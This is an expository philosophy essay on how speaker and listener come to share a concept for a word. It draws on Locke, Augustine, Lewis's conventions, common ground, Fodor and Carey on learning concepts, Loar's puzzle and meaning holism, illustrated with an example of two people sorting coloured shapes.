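# Shared meaning in communication: how speaker and listener come to have the same concept for a word

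## Words, concepts and things: the basic terms

Two people share a meaning when a word brings to mind the same concept in both of them, or concepts similar enough for their purpose. Philosophers have asked since antiquity how this happens. Psychologists study it in children learning to talk and in adults in conversation. Other researchers study it with mathematical models and simulated agents, some of which need a common vocabulary themselves.

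Most words look and sound nothing like what they stand for. Someone who knows no English can get some idea of what a drawing of a dog stands for, but not of what the sound "dog" stands for. It seems that such a word can only call up what the listener is already able to think of, a view that goes back at least to Augustine. If that is right, it is puzzling how anyone ever gets a new idea from hearing someone talk.

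### Nine objects on a table

Suppose Ann and Ben each sort nine objects into three piles. The objects are a ball, a cube and a cone in each of three colours: red, blue and yellow. Ann sorts by colour and Ben by shape. Then Ann points at the red ball and says "bim", a word she has just made up for red things. Ben looks at the ball, repeats "bim" perfectly, and concludes that it means a ball. The table shows who would now call each object a bim.

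| | Ball | Cube | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Ann and Ben | Ann only | Ann only |
| Blue | Ben only | neither | neither |
| Yellow | Ben only | neither | neither |

Ann and Ben agree about five of the nine objects and disagree about four, but neither of them has noticed yet. If Ann points at the red ball again, Ben will say "bim". If she asks him whether the blue cube is a bim, he will say no, and she will think the lesson went well. They will discover the disagreement only when somebody asks about one of those four, such as a red cube or a yellow ball.

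People ordinarily use the word "meaning" for several different things. The *label* is the sound "bim" itself, apart from what anyone uses it for. A written string or an electrical signal can also be a label. The *referent* is the thing or kind in the world that someone uses the label to talk about. When Ann points, the referent is the ball she is pointing at, and when she uses the word in general, it is red things. A *category* is the set of cases that a person groups together, so Ann's category contains three red objects and Ben's contains three balls. The *concept* behind a category is a mental capacity to pick out a kind of thing, a property or a relation and to reason about it. *Sign* is the broadest of these terms and covers anything that brings something else to mind, including Ann's pointing finger.

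A concept differs from a category in that it applies beyond the cases at hand. If someone puts a red ring on the table, Ann's category gains a member, but her concept stays the same. A concept also supports expectations. If the red ball leaves paint on their fingers, Ann may well expect the red cube to do the same, and Ben may become careful with the blue ball.

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, often pictured as something like words in an inner language. Other philosophers think concepts are abilities, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats. Still others think they are abstract meanings that many minds can grasp. The ability view is useful for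 comparing two people because an observer can see how each of them sorts things and what each expects. The ability may still depend on an underlying representation, as critics of the view think it must. Even if concepts are representations in individual minds, Ann and Ben can have the same one, just as two speakers can each say the word "chair".

### Sharing a label, a referent or a concept

After the lesson, Ann and Ben share a label and, at least for the moment, a referent, since both are thinking of the same ball. They do not share the concept Ann meant to attach to the word. An English speaker who says "dog" and a French speaker who says "chien" are in roughly the reverse position, since they share a concept but use different labels.

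People can also share a referent but think of it through different concepts. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives the old example of the Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star and did not realise that both were Venus. If one stargazer had only the first concept and another had only the second, they would be thinking about the same planet, but one would get up early to look for it and the other would wait until dusk.

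Two people have matching concepts when they sort cases in nearly the same way and draw nearly the same inferences. Neither a shared label nor a shared referent guarantees this, so asking whether two people "mean the same" is too imprecise. Shea observes that people must share something to communicate at all. On one view, they must share the referent and the information about it that matters in the context.

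### Locke on what words signify

Ben's mistake would not have surprised John Locke. Locke, in Book 3 of *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690), began from the fact that nobody can see another person's thoughts. People therefore needed some outward sign to make them known, and spoken sounds suited the purpose because people can make so many of them so quickly. On his account a word stands, in the first instance, only for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. ("Idea" was his word for what philosophers now call a concept, although he often seems to have been thinking of mental images.)

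Locke argues that if a speaker used a word for an idea he did not have, he would not know what the word stood for, so it would not be a sign of anything. Even someone reporting another person's ideas must use his own ideas to do so. For example, a child who has noticed only the shining yellow colour of gold uses the word "gold" for that colour, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone who has observed the metal better adds great weight to the idea, another person adds that it melts, and another that it is malleable. They all use the word "gold", but each can express only his own idea by it.

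Yet people assume that a listener attaches the same idea to a word as they do, because otherwise the two of them would be speaking different languages. Locke called this giving words "a secret reference" to the ideas in other people's minds, and people rarely check whether the ideas match. Locke also noticed that people learn many words before they have the ideas for them, and then speak them much as parrots do. Ben does have a concept for "bim", but it is the wrong one.

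Locke's chapter *Of the Imperfection of Words* includes a story about how long people can use the same word for different ideas without noticing. Locke was at a meeting of learned physicians who were debating whether any liquor passes through the filaments of the nerves. After a good while, he asked them to settle first what "liquor" signified. They were a little surprised, since each thought he understood the word very well. They then found that each used it for a different idea, and that they differed very little about the nerves. Locke thought everyday conversation could tolerate much of this, because colour and shape are enough to tell gold from an apple, but strict reasoning needs more than that.

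Many philosophers would now say that Locke gave the world too small a role in fixing what words mean. On Locke's account, the child has applied "gold" correctly to his own idea, but it seems more natural to say that the child is wrong about gold. Shea separates two senses of "picking out". A concept refers to certain things, and a thinker also uses it to classify things, sometimes wrongly. A man who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles still has a concept that refers to inflammation of the joints, which is why a doctor can tell him he is mistaken.

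If Ben intends "bim" to cover whatever Ann uses it for, then perhaps his word does refer to red things, even though he would go on handing her balls. Sharing a referent in this limited way explains why it makes sense to correct him, but he still needs to be corrected.

### What makes a symbol conventional

Locke thought the link between a sound and an idea was arbitrary, because if it were natural, all men would have one language. As Jonathan Bennett's modernised edition of the *Essay* (2004) explains, "arbitrary" then meant dependent on human choice and did not imply that the choice was random. Some words, such as those that imitate a noise, are exceptions, but Smith (1998), in *Language, conventionality of*, notes that they are few.

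One person's choice does not make a language, however. Locke noted that even the emperor Augustus admitted he could not make a new Latin word. Common use ties a sound to an idea across a whole population, and Locke said it does so by "tacit consent". The philosopher W. V. Quine worried that the first agreement would already have required a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about the same problem, in which a parliament of speechless elders meets and agrees to call a cow a cow.

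In *Convention* (1969), the American philosopher David Lewis set out to answer Quine by arguing that a convention does not require agreement, because it is a solution to what he called a coordination problem. Suppose two people want to have dinner together and can go to either of two restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet, at either restaurant, and 0 if they do not. Two outcomes are then stable, both diners at one restaurant or both at the other, because neither diner could gain by going elsewhere alone. The payoffs do not determine which of these outcomes occurs, but precedent can. If they met at the first restaurant last week, each has some reason to expect the other there again, and each further dinner there strengthens that expectation.

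Lewis first gives a rough definition of a convention as a regularity in a group's behaviour that everyone conforms to, expects everyone else to conform to, and prefers to conform to provided that the others do. His fuller definition adds that all this is common knowledge in the group, and that people would have been just as ready to follow some other regularity if the rest had followed it. For example, the telephone system in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents fell into the habit that the original caller rang back. It would have worked just as well for the other party to ring back while the original caller waited.

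A *conventional symbol* is a sign linked to its meaning only by agreement or habit, so another sign would have served as well. Ann could have said "dax" instead of "bim". Users need not realise this. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion taught them that theirs was the only possible language, and argued that their words would still be conventional. Some later writers treat conventionality as a matter of degree, which seems sensible and is consistent with "bim" being conventional.

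Lewis's theory, from which the study of signalling games grew, explains very well how a group can keep to one label among many. It also helps explain where Ann and Ben go wrong. Lewis wrote that precedent guides people when past cases bear "some conspicuous analogy" to one another and to the present one. Ann and Ben have only one precedent, the red ball. Ann sees an analogy with other red things, while Ben sees one with other balls, so both can sincerely believe that they are keeping to the convention.

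### Common ground

Conventions depend on what people expect of one another, and so does almost everything else in conversation. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) illustrates this with Ken and Maggy, who agree one morning in London to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting, believe that the other expects it, and believe that both of them see this. Their *common ground* is everything that each of them takes to be known to both in this open way.

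Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred to say that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she will be in town, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent a single email to both of them, the information would have become common ground.

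It is hard to say exactly what this openness is. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, starts from common belief, which a group has when everyone in it believes a thing, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. In the simple case, a speaker takes for granted what she believes to be common belief. The endless series looks hopeless as a description of what goes on in people's heads. Clark counts 30 separate propositions in its first four levels for two people (2 + 4 + 8 + 16), and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists.

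Lewis had already offered a way round this, which works through a publicly available *basis*. For Ken and Maggy the basis is the agreement they made that morning, and three conditions have to hold:

1. Ken and Maggy each have reason to believe that they made the agreement.
2. The agreement indicates to each of them that they both have reason to believe they made it.
3. The agreement indicates to each of them that they will both go to the museum at noon.

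Here "indicates" means that if a person has reason to believe in the agreement, they thereby have reason to believe the further thing. The endless series of reasons follows logically from these conditions, and nobody has to think it through. But the derivation also needs a premise that Lewis relied on and Vromen (2023) sets out in *Reasoning with reasons*: the parties must have reason to believe that they share background information and ways of generalising from experience, closely enough for the same event to indicate the same things to each of them.

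This premise fails for Ann and Ben. They both saw her point, and each saw that the other saw, so it is common ground that Ann called that ball "bim". But the event indicates to Ann that "bim" is a word for red things, and to Ben that it is a word for balls, because they have different habits of sorting. Each will probably assume that the meaning has become common ground too.

The theory allows for such errors. According to Stalnaker, what a speaker takes to be common belief may differ from what is actually common belief, provided someone in the conversation believes something false. *Using Language* (Clark, 1996) describes a father and son looking at a shell on a beach. The father thinks they both take it for a snail shell, while the son thinks they both take it for a conch. The father discovers the misunderstanding only later, when he mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail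 shell?"

Ann and Ben have only one episode at a table to rely on when they use "bim", but people have more to rely on when they use established words. Clark distinguishes personal common ground, which rests on experiences particular people have shared, from communal common ground, which rests on belonging to the same community. Two doctors who have never met can each assume that the other knows the word "infarction".

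Their case raises three questions. Did Ben need to have the concept of red before Ann's word could help him? (Presumably he can see colours and just did not sort by them, but a listener who could not see them would have more difficulty.) How close must his concept be to hers for them to understand each other, given that they already agree about five out of nine objects? And how could two people who cannot observe each other's thoughts come to have matching concepts?

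## Why a sign cannot be understood without the concept

Suppose that Ben had been blind from birth. Ann could put the red ball in his hands and say "bim", and he could repeat the word perfectly, but the sound would tell him nothing about the colour. The general argument behind this has four steps:

1. A conventional symbol does not resemble what it stands for, so nobody can tell what it means by examining the symbol itself.
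2. Hearing it can therefore bring a meaning to mind only by reviving a link that the listener has already made between the label and a concept.
3. A link needs something at its other end, so the listener cannot have linked the label to a concept he lacks.
4. The symbol alone therefore cannot give anyone a new concept.

### Augustine and the word "sarabarae"

Augustine wrote *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher") in about 389 as a conversation with his son Adeodatus. The two first conclude that nothing can be taught without signs. Augustine then argues for the opposite extreme, that nothing can be taught through signs. Motloch (2024), in *Signs, language and knowledge in Augustine's De Magistro*, points out that these theses cannot both be true but can both be false, so refuting one does not establish the other.

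The thesis that nothing can be taught without signs comes from a difficulty in explaining words. Adeodatus tries to say what each word in a line of Virgil stands for, but he explains the Latin "ex" only by replacing it with "de", another word for "from". He could point at a wall to explain the word "wall", but a pointing finger is itself a sign, because it directs attention to the wall and is not the wall. Acting out a word can also mislead. If someone asks what walking is and Adeodatus gets up and walks, the questioner may think that walking means hurrying, or going exactly that far. Ben made much the same mistake about the red ball.

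Augustine answers with the example of a man who knows nothing about bird-catching and watches a bird-catcher at work. If the man is intelligent enough, he will grasp the whole craft from the part he has seen, without being given a sign. Nawar (2015), in *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding*, observes that neither speaker explains how intelligence lets him learn the whole craft from a few cases. This is a serious gap, since Adeodatus had just raised the same problem about walking. Still, people plainly learn some things by watching, which is enough to refute the thesis.

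To argue the opposite thesis, Augustine uses the word "sarabarae" from the Book of Daniel, where three young men come out of a furnace with their sarabarae unharmed. Peter King notes in his translation of Augustine that the word's form and meaning are extremely unclear, which makes it a suitable example. Augustine argues that if it names certain head-coverings, hearing it did not teach him what a head or a covering is, because he already knew both from seeing them. Even "caput", the ordinary Latin word for a head, was once just noise to him. In a passage translated in *Augustine on Words, Signs, Thought, and Things in De Magistro* (Noone, 2020), he explains that he learned this sign through his knowledge of the thing, by hearing the word many times, noticing when people said it, and discovering that it stood for something he already knew very well by sight.

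Augustine then puts his case as a dilemma. When we hear a word, we either know what it signifies or we do not. If we know, the word reminds us of something and we learn nothing. If we do not know, it cannot even remind us, though it may prompt us to go and look.

The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases. A reader of Daniel who has never met the word "sarabarae" can work out from the rest of the story that the young men were probably wearing them and that fire could have damaged them. People also often learn facts from words. In one of Nawar's examples, a man who already knows what cats and parrots are learns from his neighbour that his cat has eaten her parrot. Augustine's thesis is plausible only if it is about concepts and not facts.

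Scholars disagree about what kind of knowledge Augustine was discussing. The classicist Myles Burnyeat thought Augustine was denying that words can pass on a grasp of explanations, such as the grasp someone has when they really understand a mathematical proof. Nawar argues that most of the discussion concerns the more basic knowledge of what a thing is and what its name means. On this reading, a person must know what a thing is before they can learn what its name means. For example, they must know what a head is to learn what "head" means.

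### Locke's blind man

Locke held that nobody can make a word a sign of an idea he lacks, and he thought the listener faces a corresponding limit. Long use can tie a sound to an idea so firmly that hearing the word calls up the idea almost as readily as encountering the thing itself. Without such a tie, according to Locke, the only simple idea a word can produce is the idea of its own sound. He gives this as one reason why most words are general. If a shepherd gave every sheep its own name, the names would mean nothing to someone who had never encountered those sheep.

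Locke argued that nobody can define the name of a simple idea, meaning one that has no parts, such as the taste of pineapple or the colour scarlet. A definition explains a word through several others that stand for different ideas. Those ideas can together make up a complex idea, but not a simple one, because it has no parts. A synonym avoids this problem but only translates the word. Locke complained that philosophers who defined motion as "passage from one place to another" had merely given a synonym, since passage is motion.

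Explaining what causes an idea does not help either. Some of Locke's contemporaries said that light was many little globules striking the back of the eye. Locke replied that a blind man could understand every word of this and still have no idea of light. He also told a story about a studious blind man who had consulted books and friends about the names of colours, and who boasted one day that he now understood that "scarlet" signified something like the sound of a trumpet.

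The story is less decisive than it looks, because the blind man got more wrong than he needed to. His friends could have told him that scarlet is a colour, that nobody can hear it, and that it is closer to orange than to blue. Knowing this, he could have followed a good deal of conversation about scarlet, although he still could not have picked out a scarlet coat. Words can evidently help someone to reason about a thing even where they cannot help him to pick it out. (People use many words that they only partly understand.)

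### Definitions

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that people learn new concepts from definitions. Locke agreed that they do. In his example, someone who had seen all the colours separately, but never a rainbow, could come to understand "rainbow" perfectly from a description of its shape, size, position and the order of its colours.

A definition can give a listener a new concept through words alone, but it takes several words, and the listener must already have concepts for them. No description of a rainbow would therefore work for someone born blind. The words in a definition may have definitions too, but this cannot go on forever, so some words must get their meaning in another way. Locke mentioned this regress but did not rely on it, because it does not show which words are undefinable.

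Augustine also allowed that people can imagine things they have never seen. On Nawar's reading, a person who has never seen a flamingo can form an idea of one from a description, provided he has seen birds or something like them. But Augustine did not call this learning, because such an idea may well be wrong, and if it is right, that is largely luck. He contrasted his idea of Carthage, which he had seen, with his idea of Alexandria, which he had not.

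Nawar defends him with the example of churidars, which are long trousers, originally from South Asia, baggy at the hips but tight at the ankles. Nawar thinks it unlikely that anyone could imagine them from this description well enough to recognise a pair on sight. That seems too pessimistic. Most people who heard the description could probably pick out the churidars from a row of jeans and flared trousers, and a longer description would help them do better. A description usually gives less information than a look does, but it still gives the listener a new concept.

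### Pictures and demonstrations

The argument applies only to conventional symbols. A photograph of churidars shows some of their shape, so a viewer can learn things from it that nobody has put into words. Similarly, someone demonstrates a knot by tying one. Neither the viewer nor the onlooker needs to have linked the sign to a concept beforehand.

A sign's likeness to a thing helps only people who can perceive that likeness. A picture of a pineapple will not give anyone its taste. Comparing the taste with those of other fruits may bring a person closer, but Locke thought the resulting ideas would still be very different from the true taste.

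A likeness also does not show which of its features matter. The red ball that Ann pointed at is exactly the same colour as every other bim, but Ben still misunderstood her. She could have added "look at the colour", but that would have helped only if he knew what a colour was. Motloch quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that telling someone "That is called 'sepia'" will help him to understand the word if he already knows that the speaker means to explain a colour word.

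### Where the first concepts come from

If definitions only combine concepts that people already have, people must get some concepts in another way. Locke thought these came from experience. According to Nawar, Augustine thought that people get concepts such as fire and walking by perceiving things, but that some others, including mathematical and moral ones, are already in the mind.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor went much further in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, because the only account anyone had of concept learning was that people form hypotheses and test them. Suppose Ben, with his sight restored, guesses that "bim" means a ball. When Ann calls a red cube a bim, he drops that guess and tries "red thing", which turns out to be right. He could not have tried "red thing" unless he was already able to think of things as red. He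 has learned which of his concepts goes with the word, but he has not gained a new one.

Fodor concluded that people are born with an inner language of thought that can already express anything they will ever be able to say in a language they learn. In 1975 he could still allow that babies lack complicated concepts, such as that of a carburettor, and later build them out of simple innate ones. He later came to think that very few words have proper definitions, which would make most of the concepts behind ordinary words basic, and therefore innate. He added that an innate concept might lie dormant until an experience triggered it, much as a duckling starts to follow the first moving thing it sees.

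Many people think this conclusion shows that a premise must be wrong. The most likely candidate is the premise that all concept learning consists of testing hypotheses the learner can already state. Fodor in effect left two ways to get a concept, assembling it from old ones or having an experience trigger it. The psychologist Susan Carey argued for a third in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). She accepted that infants start with some innate concepts, but held that learners can go beyond them by using placeholders, which are symbols that a learner connects with other symbols before understanding what any of them stands for.

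A physics student, for example, may memorise that force equals mass times acceleration with only a vague notion of mass that does not distinguish it from weight. She learns from the formula how the three words depend on one another. As she works through problems and experiments, she gradually finds an interpretation that fits both the formula and the results. Carey's best-known case is how children learn to count, but she also discusses lessons for children who do not yet distinguish weight from density. The teachers used diagrams in which boxes stood for an object's size and dots for its weight, so that density was the number of dots in each box. The children could reason about how crowded the dots were before they could reason about density, and could then apply that reasoning to density.

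Critics such as the philosopher Georges Rey have objected that this only postpones the difficulty. The child must eventually arrive at the right interpretation of "density", and it seems that she cannot consider that interpretation unless she can already think it.

Whether a child has the concept of density before she is taught about it depends on what it takes to have a concept. If it is enough that her mind could come to represent density with suitable experience, then every child who learns about density had the concept all along. But if a concept is a capacity to pick things out and reason about them, she did not have it before the lessons, because she could not tell a heavy object from one made of dense material. Fodor's argument shows that she must have started with something to build from, but not that she started with the concept of density. Carey describes at least the outline of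 how she might have built that concept.

### What is left of the argument

The form of a conventional symbol reveals nothing about its meaning. A word heard without any context can therefore only call up a concept that the listener already links to it. In ordinary use, listeners can also make new links on the spot, using the surrounding words and whatever they can see.

The weakest claim is that a sign can be linked only to a concept. A physics student links "mass" to "force" and "acceleration" long before she has the concept of mass, and those links help her acquire it.

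The conclusion that a symbol alone cannot supply a new concept therefore holds, but it rules out less than it first seems to, because teachers rarely offer a symbol alone. They add other words, examples and corrections, and the learner needs to know enough already to build on these. If Ben were blind, Ann could still teach him that bims are all of one colour, and tell him which three objects on the table are bims. He could reason about those three as well as she can, but if someone added a fourth bim, he would have to ask whether it was one.

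## How alike the two concepts must be

Ann and Ben agree about five of the nine objects on their table. Whether that is enough for Ben to understand her depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers have given four main answers. Some hold that speaker and hearer need only think of the same thing, and others that they must also think of it in a similar way. Others are stricter and require exactly the same content, meaning whatever a thought or statement represents as being so. The fourth, looser answer is that similar content is enough.

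### The man on the train

The most lenient answer is that a hearer understands as long as he ends up thinking of the right thing. When Smith points at a man and tells Jones "He is a stockbroker", Jones understands, on this view, if he comes to believe of that man that he is a stockbroker. The American philosopher Brian Loar argued against this view in 1976, and *Loar's Puzzle, Similarity, and Knowledge of Reference* (Onofri 2019) examines his argument at length.

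Every morning Smith and Jones see a certain man on the train, and they have just been talking about him. The same man is now giving an interview on television, but neither of them realises it is him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, but Jones thinks he means the man on the train. Jones now believes the right man is a stockbroker, but he has misunderstood Smith.

Onofri imagines how the two might find this out. Jones asks how Smith knows, and whether it has to do with what the man reads on the train. Smith replies that he meant the man in the interview and has no idea what the man on the train does for a living. Jones apologises. Both think there was a misunderstanding, and they seem to be right.

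Jones's new belief is true, but Heck (1995) argues in *The Sense of Communication* that true beliefs are not enough, because people want knowledge from one another. Heck is answering the argument that if two people use a name for the same person, it does not matter how differently they think of him, because whenever one says something true about him, the other will come to believe something true. Suppose Alex knows that George Orwell wrote *1984* and tells Tony so. Tony can come to know it too by understanding Alex and trusting her. If Tony instead came away believing that Eric Blair wrote *1984*, her belief would also be true, because that was Orwell's real name. But she would have no good reason to believe it unless she knew that Blair was Orwell.

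Jones is in the same position. If he wants advice about shares and approaches the man on the train tomorrow, he will be talking to a stockbroker, but only because the two men he thinks are different happen to be the same man. If they had been different men, Smith's remark might have led him to someone who was not a stockbroker.

### Ways of thinking of the same thing

Loar concluded that the hearer must think of the referent in something like the way the speaker does. In his example, communication fails because Smith thinks of the stockbroker as someone giving an interview, whereas Jones thinks of him as a fellow passenger. Many philosophers hold some version of this view. Heck's argument supports a more cautious conclusion, that people who understand a name must share more than its referent, but Heck says very little about what else they must share.

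One difficulty is that people in ordinary conversation often have to think of the same thing differently. If Paula tells Charlotte "You are tall", Paula thinks of Charlotte as the person in front of her, while Charlotte thinks of herself as "I", yet Charlotte fully understands what Paula said. Onofri develops this difficulty with two stories about a man called Lingens.

In one story, a hotel security guard sees on camera that someone is following a guest. He gets the guest's number and texts him "You are in danger". The guest, Lingens, reads the message and leaves. Lingens had glanced at the same screen while checking in, but the picture was blurred and he decided that the man in it was someone else. He has understood the warning even though the guard thinks of him as the man in the video and Lingens would deny being that man.

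In the other story, Lingens secretly writes novels under the name Leo Peter. An acquaintance who does not know this asks him to carry a note to Peter. While he waits for the note, Lingens has a bout of amnesia and forgets his pen name and the errand. He reads the words "You are a great writer" in the note and takes them as a compliment to himself. The note is about him, but he has misunderstood it. The writer of the note and the reader think of Lingens in very different ways, but so do the guard and his guest. This difference therefore cannot explain why communication fails only in the story of the note.

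Onofri proposes instead that a hearer understands if he knows that he and the speaker are thinking of the same thing. He does not know this if he is right only because he is mistaken about someone's identity. The test is whether he would still be right if his mistaken belief were true. Jones fails it because he would have picked the wrong man if the man on television were someone else. Lingens fails too, because he would have been wrong about the note if Leo Peter were someone else. But if the man in the video were someone else, the text message would, according to Onofri, still be about its recipient.

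That last judgement is debatable, because the guard would surely say he had meant to warn the man in the video. Onofri can reply that the guard's words referred to one man while the guard had another in mind, but then it is less obvious that the guest would have understood him.

The philosopher Ray Buchanan offered a different solution in 2014. He agreed that Jones misunderstands, but denied that this shows Smith's words mean anything more than their referent. A speaker usually expects the hearer to work out the referent from a particular clue, and to recognise that he is meant to use it. Smith expected Jones to use the presence of a man on the screen in front of them. Jones relied on their earlier conversation instead, so he identified the right man but missed part of what Smith intended.

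Onofri objects that this condition is either too strict or too lax. If the guard expected his guest to think of the man in the video, the warning failed. If he expected the guest to see only that the message had an addressee, Lingens met the same condition when he read the note. But Buchanan seems to have a good reply. The guard expected Lingens to rely on the message having come to his own phone, and Lingens did. The acquaintance expected him to rely on their agreement that he would deliver the note, but he had forgotten it.

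Under either proposal, communication fails because of how the hearer arrived at the referent, and the two people need not have similar concepts. Both proposals work better for "he" or a name than for a general word such as "stockbroker". If Jones thinks stockbrokers sell cattle, he has misunderstood Smith whichever man he has in mind. Similarly, Ben saw which ball Ann was pointing at, but he was mistaken about the word.

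### Exactly the same content

In *Communication in the Face of Mismatch*, Simpson (2024) argues that people often communicate even when the hearer does not grasp the very content that the speaker expresses. Simpson calls the view that the hearer must grasp it the received view. Simpson cites an experiment in which the psychologist Asifa Majid asked Dutch speakers to colour in the arm on a drawing of a body. Half coloured everything from the shoulder down, including the hand, and the other half left the hand blank. If someone in the first group tells someone in the second, "I had to keep my arm in a cast for two weeks," the listener may imagine that the hand was free, but they can still have a perfectly good conversation about the accident.

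Abreu Zavaleta, in *Communication and Variance*, argues that two people hardly ever give a statement exactly the same content. Suppose Anna tells John that a box is heavy. On a scale of heaviness from 0 to 1, Anna may count things as heavy from 0.7 upwards, and John from 0.71. There are so many possible cut-offs that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had chosen the same one, just as two mercury thermometers in the same liquid will hardly ever show exactly the same reading. The same is true of "run", because people differ about how fast a jogger must go to count as running. Abreu Zavaleta thinks the argument holds even if nobody has such an exact cut-off in mind, because there are also very many slightly different vague contents, and two people are no more likely to settle on the same one.

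These differences are small. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore described a much larger one in the early 1990s, when they attacked meaning holism. This is the view that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on one another, usually because a word's meaning depends on everything its user believes or would infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) traces such connections from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". If Ann discovers, but Ben does not, that one of her bims leaves paint on her fingers, then on this view they no longer mean the same by "paint" or "finger" or, through such connections, "Australia".

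Fodor and Lepore concluded that if holism is true, no two people ever mean the same thing by what they say. Two people also could never disagree about a claim, because each would attach a different meaning to the sentence. Nobody could change her mind, because the sentence she now rejects would no longer mean what it meant when she accepted it. People could understand one another only if they shared all their beliefs, and then they could not tell each other anything new.

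Fodor and Lepore took these consequences as reasons to reject holism, but the argument for holism is hard to answer. At least some beliefs seem to belong to the meaning of a word. Someone who denies that squirrels are animals, for example, probably does not understand "squirrel". Yet it is hard to find a principle that separates such beliefs from a person's other beliefs about squirrels, and Quine argued that there is none. Holists infer that all of a person's beliefs about squirrels belong to the meaning of "squirrel".

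Fodor and Lepore favoured the kind of theory on which "squirrel" gets its meaning from a causal connection with squirrels and not from its connections with other words. It is much less clear what "unless" or "quickly" could be causally connected with. Such theories also have trouble explaining why a person who regularly calls chipmunks squirrels is making a mistake, since chipmunks cause her to use the word too.

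### Similar content

Holists usually reply that people mean similar things by their words, and that this is enough. Fodor and Lepore objected that similarity between concepts seems to require that some concepts be identical. Suppose a husband and wife have similar concepts of a cat because both believe that cats are mammals and are typically smaller than dogs. They share these beliefs only if they mean the same thing by "mammal" and "dog", which holists deny.

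In 2020 the philosopher Joey Pollock tried to answer this without giving up any part of holism. People's concepts are connected with their perceptual representations, such as the way a cat looks or sounds to them. One person's representations can resemble another's, and this resemblance lets us compare the connected concepts without first finding an identical one. The proposal is promising for cats and colours, but it is harder to see how it would work for "mortgage", which has little to do with how anything looks or sounds. It would presumably also make a blind man's concept of red very unlike Ann's, even if he could reason about red things nearly as well as she can.

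Another reply is to compare beliefs by what they are about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some holists divide meaning into two parts, one that depends on a person's other beliefs and one that depends on reference. They can then count two people's beliefs about cats as the same if those beliefs would be true in the same circumstances. Similarly, an observer can show Ann and Ben the same nine objects and see that they agree about five, without assuming that they share any concept. This is perhaps the simplest answer to Fodor and Lepore, at least for words whose examples people can sort, but a holist who thinks that meaning depends only on what is in a person's head cannot use it.

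Simpson is more interested in what kind of similarity matters, and starts from the philosopher Alexander Sandgren's theory that people have beliefs about what their own thoughts are about. If John and Mary are both looking at a puppy, for example, John is disposed to judge that any belief formed by looking at that puppy is about the same thing as his own. This judgement gives a condition that Mary's belief can meet, and Sandgren thinks it is enough for her belief to meet one of John's conditions.

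Simpson thinks this makes communication too easy. In one example, the philosopher Spinoza, who believes that everything is identical with God, tells a man called Norm that cats are wonderful. Norm mishears him and comes to believe that caps are wonderful. Cats and caps are the same thing by Spinoza's standards, so Norm's belief meets the condition, but Norm has not understood him. Simpson therefore proposes that the contents of two people's thoughts are more similar the more of these beliefs they share. The Dutch speakers disagree about the hand, but they both believe that arms begin at the shoulder and agree about where arms are in relation to the rest of the body, which is enough for a conversation about a cast.

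This account explains why similarity comes in degrees, but does not by itself answer Fodor and Lepore, who would ask what makes one person's belief the same as another's. Simpson mostly leaves this question to Pollock and other defenders of holism, but suggests as an alternative that reference might supply the content, so that the overlap in beliefs would measure only how well two people understand each other.

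It also remains open which of a person's beliefs should count. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami argued that only those relevant to the conversation do. If someone offers a guest sugar for his coffee, it matters that they both think of sugar as sweet, but their beliefs about how it is made don't matter. On this view, how alike two concepts must be depends on the conversation. The Dutch listener can follow the story of the accident, but he may go wrong if he wonders why his friend did not write to him. If the red ball and the blue cube were the only objects on the table, Ben would give Ann the right one every time she asked for a bim.

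### Failing, and nearly succeeding

Rapaport (2003), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, agrees with Fodor and Lepore that holism implies that no two people mean exactly the same thing, but he accepts this and keeps holism. He calls the result a "paradox of communication", in which people almost always fail to interpret each other exactly, yet almost always nearly succeed. His solution is that people can ignore a misunderstanding if it is small enough and reduce a larger one by negotiating.

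Rapaport describes negotiation as a repeated cycle. The hearer forms a hypothesis about what the speaker meant and tests it, often by asking a question of the form "By 'X', did you mean Y?" He can also say something and see whether the reply surprises him. If his hypothesis is wrong, he revises it and learns something for the next exchange. Two people who keep doing this come closer to understanding each other, although they may never do so fully.

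To show why small differences do not matter, Rapaport imagines two computer programs, Cassie and Oscar, whose networks of beliefs differ only in that Cassie believes a certain object is red and Oscar does not. If Cassie tells Oscar about another object, her statement will have a connection for her that it lacks for him, but he is unlikely to miss anything important.

Rapaport also quotes Bertrand Russell, who said in 1918 that it would be "absolutely fatal" if people meant the same things by their words. Russell's example was "Piccadilly". Someone who knows the street associates its name with the kind of thing one learns by walking along it, but someone who has never been to London may know only that it is an important street there. Russell thought that if a word had to mean the same to everyone, travellers could not tell people at home what they had seen.

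Russell was right that people have something to tell each other because they know different things. But a difference in knowledge implies a difference in meaning only if everything a person knows about Piccadilly is part of what he means by the name. The people at home can learn about the street from the traveller because they understand which street he is talking about, or at least that it is a street in London.

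A more practical difficulty for Rapaport is that people start negotiating only when one of them suspects a misunderstanding. People are good at repairing misunderstandings they notice, but Ann and Ben had no reason to suspect theirs.

### How much concepts differ, and how much people notice

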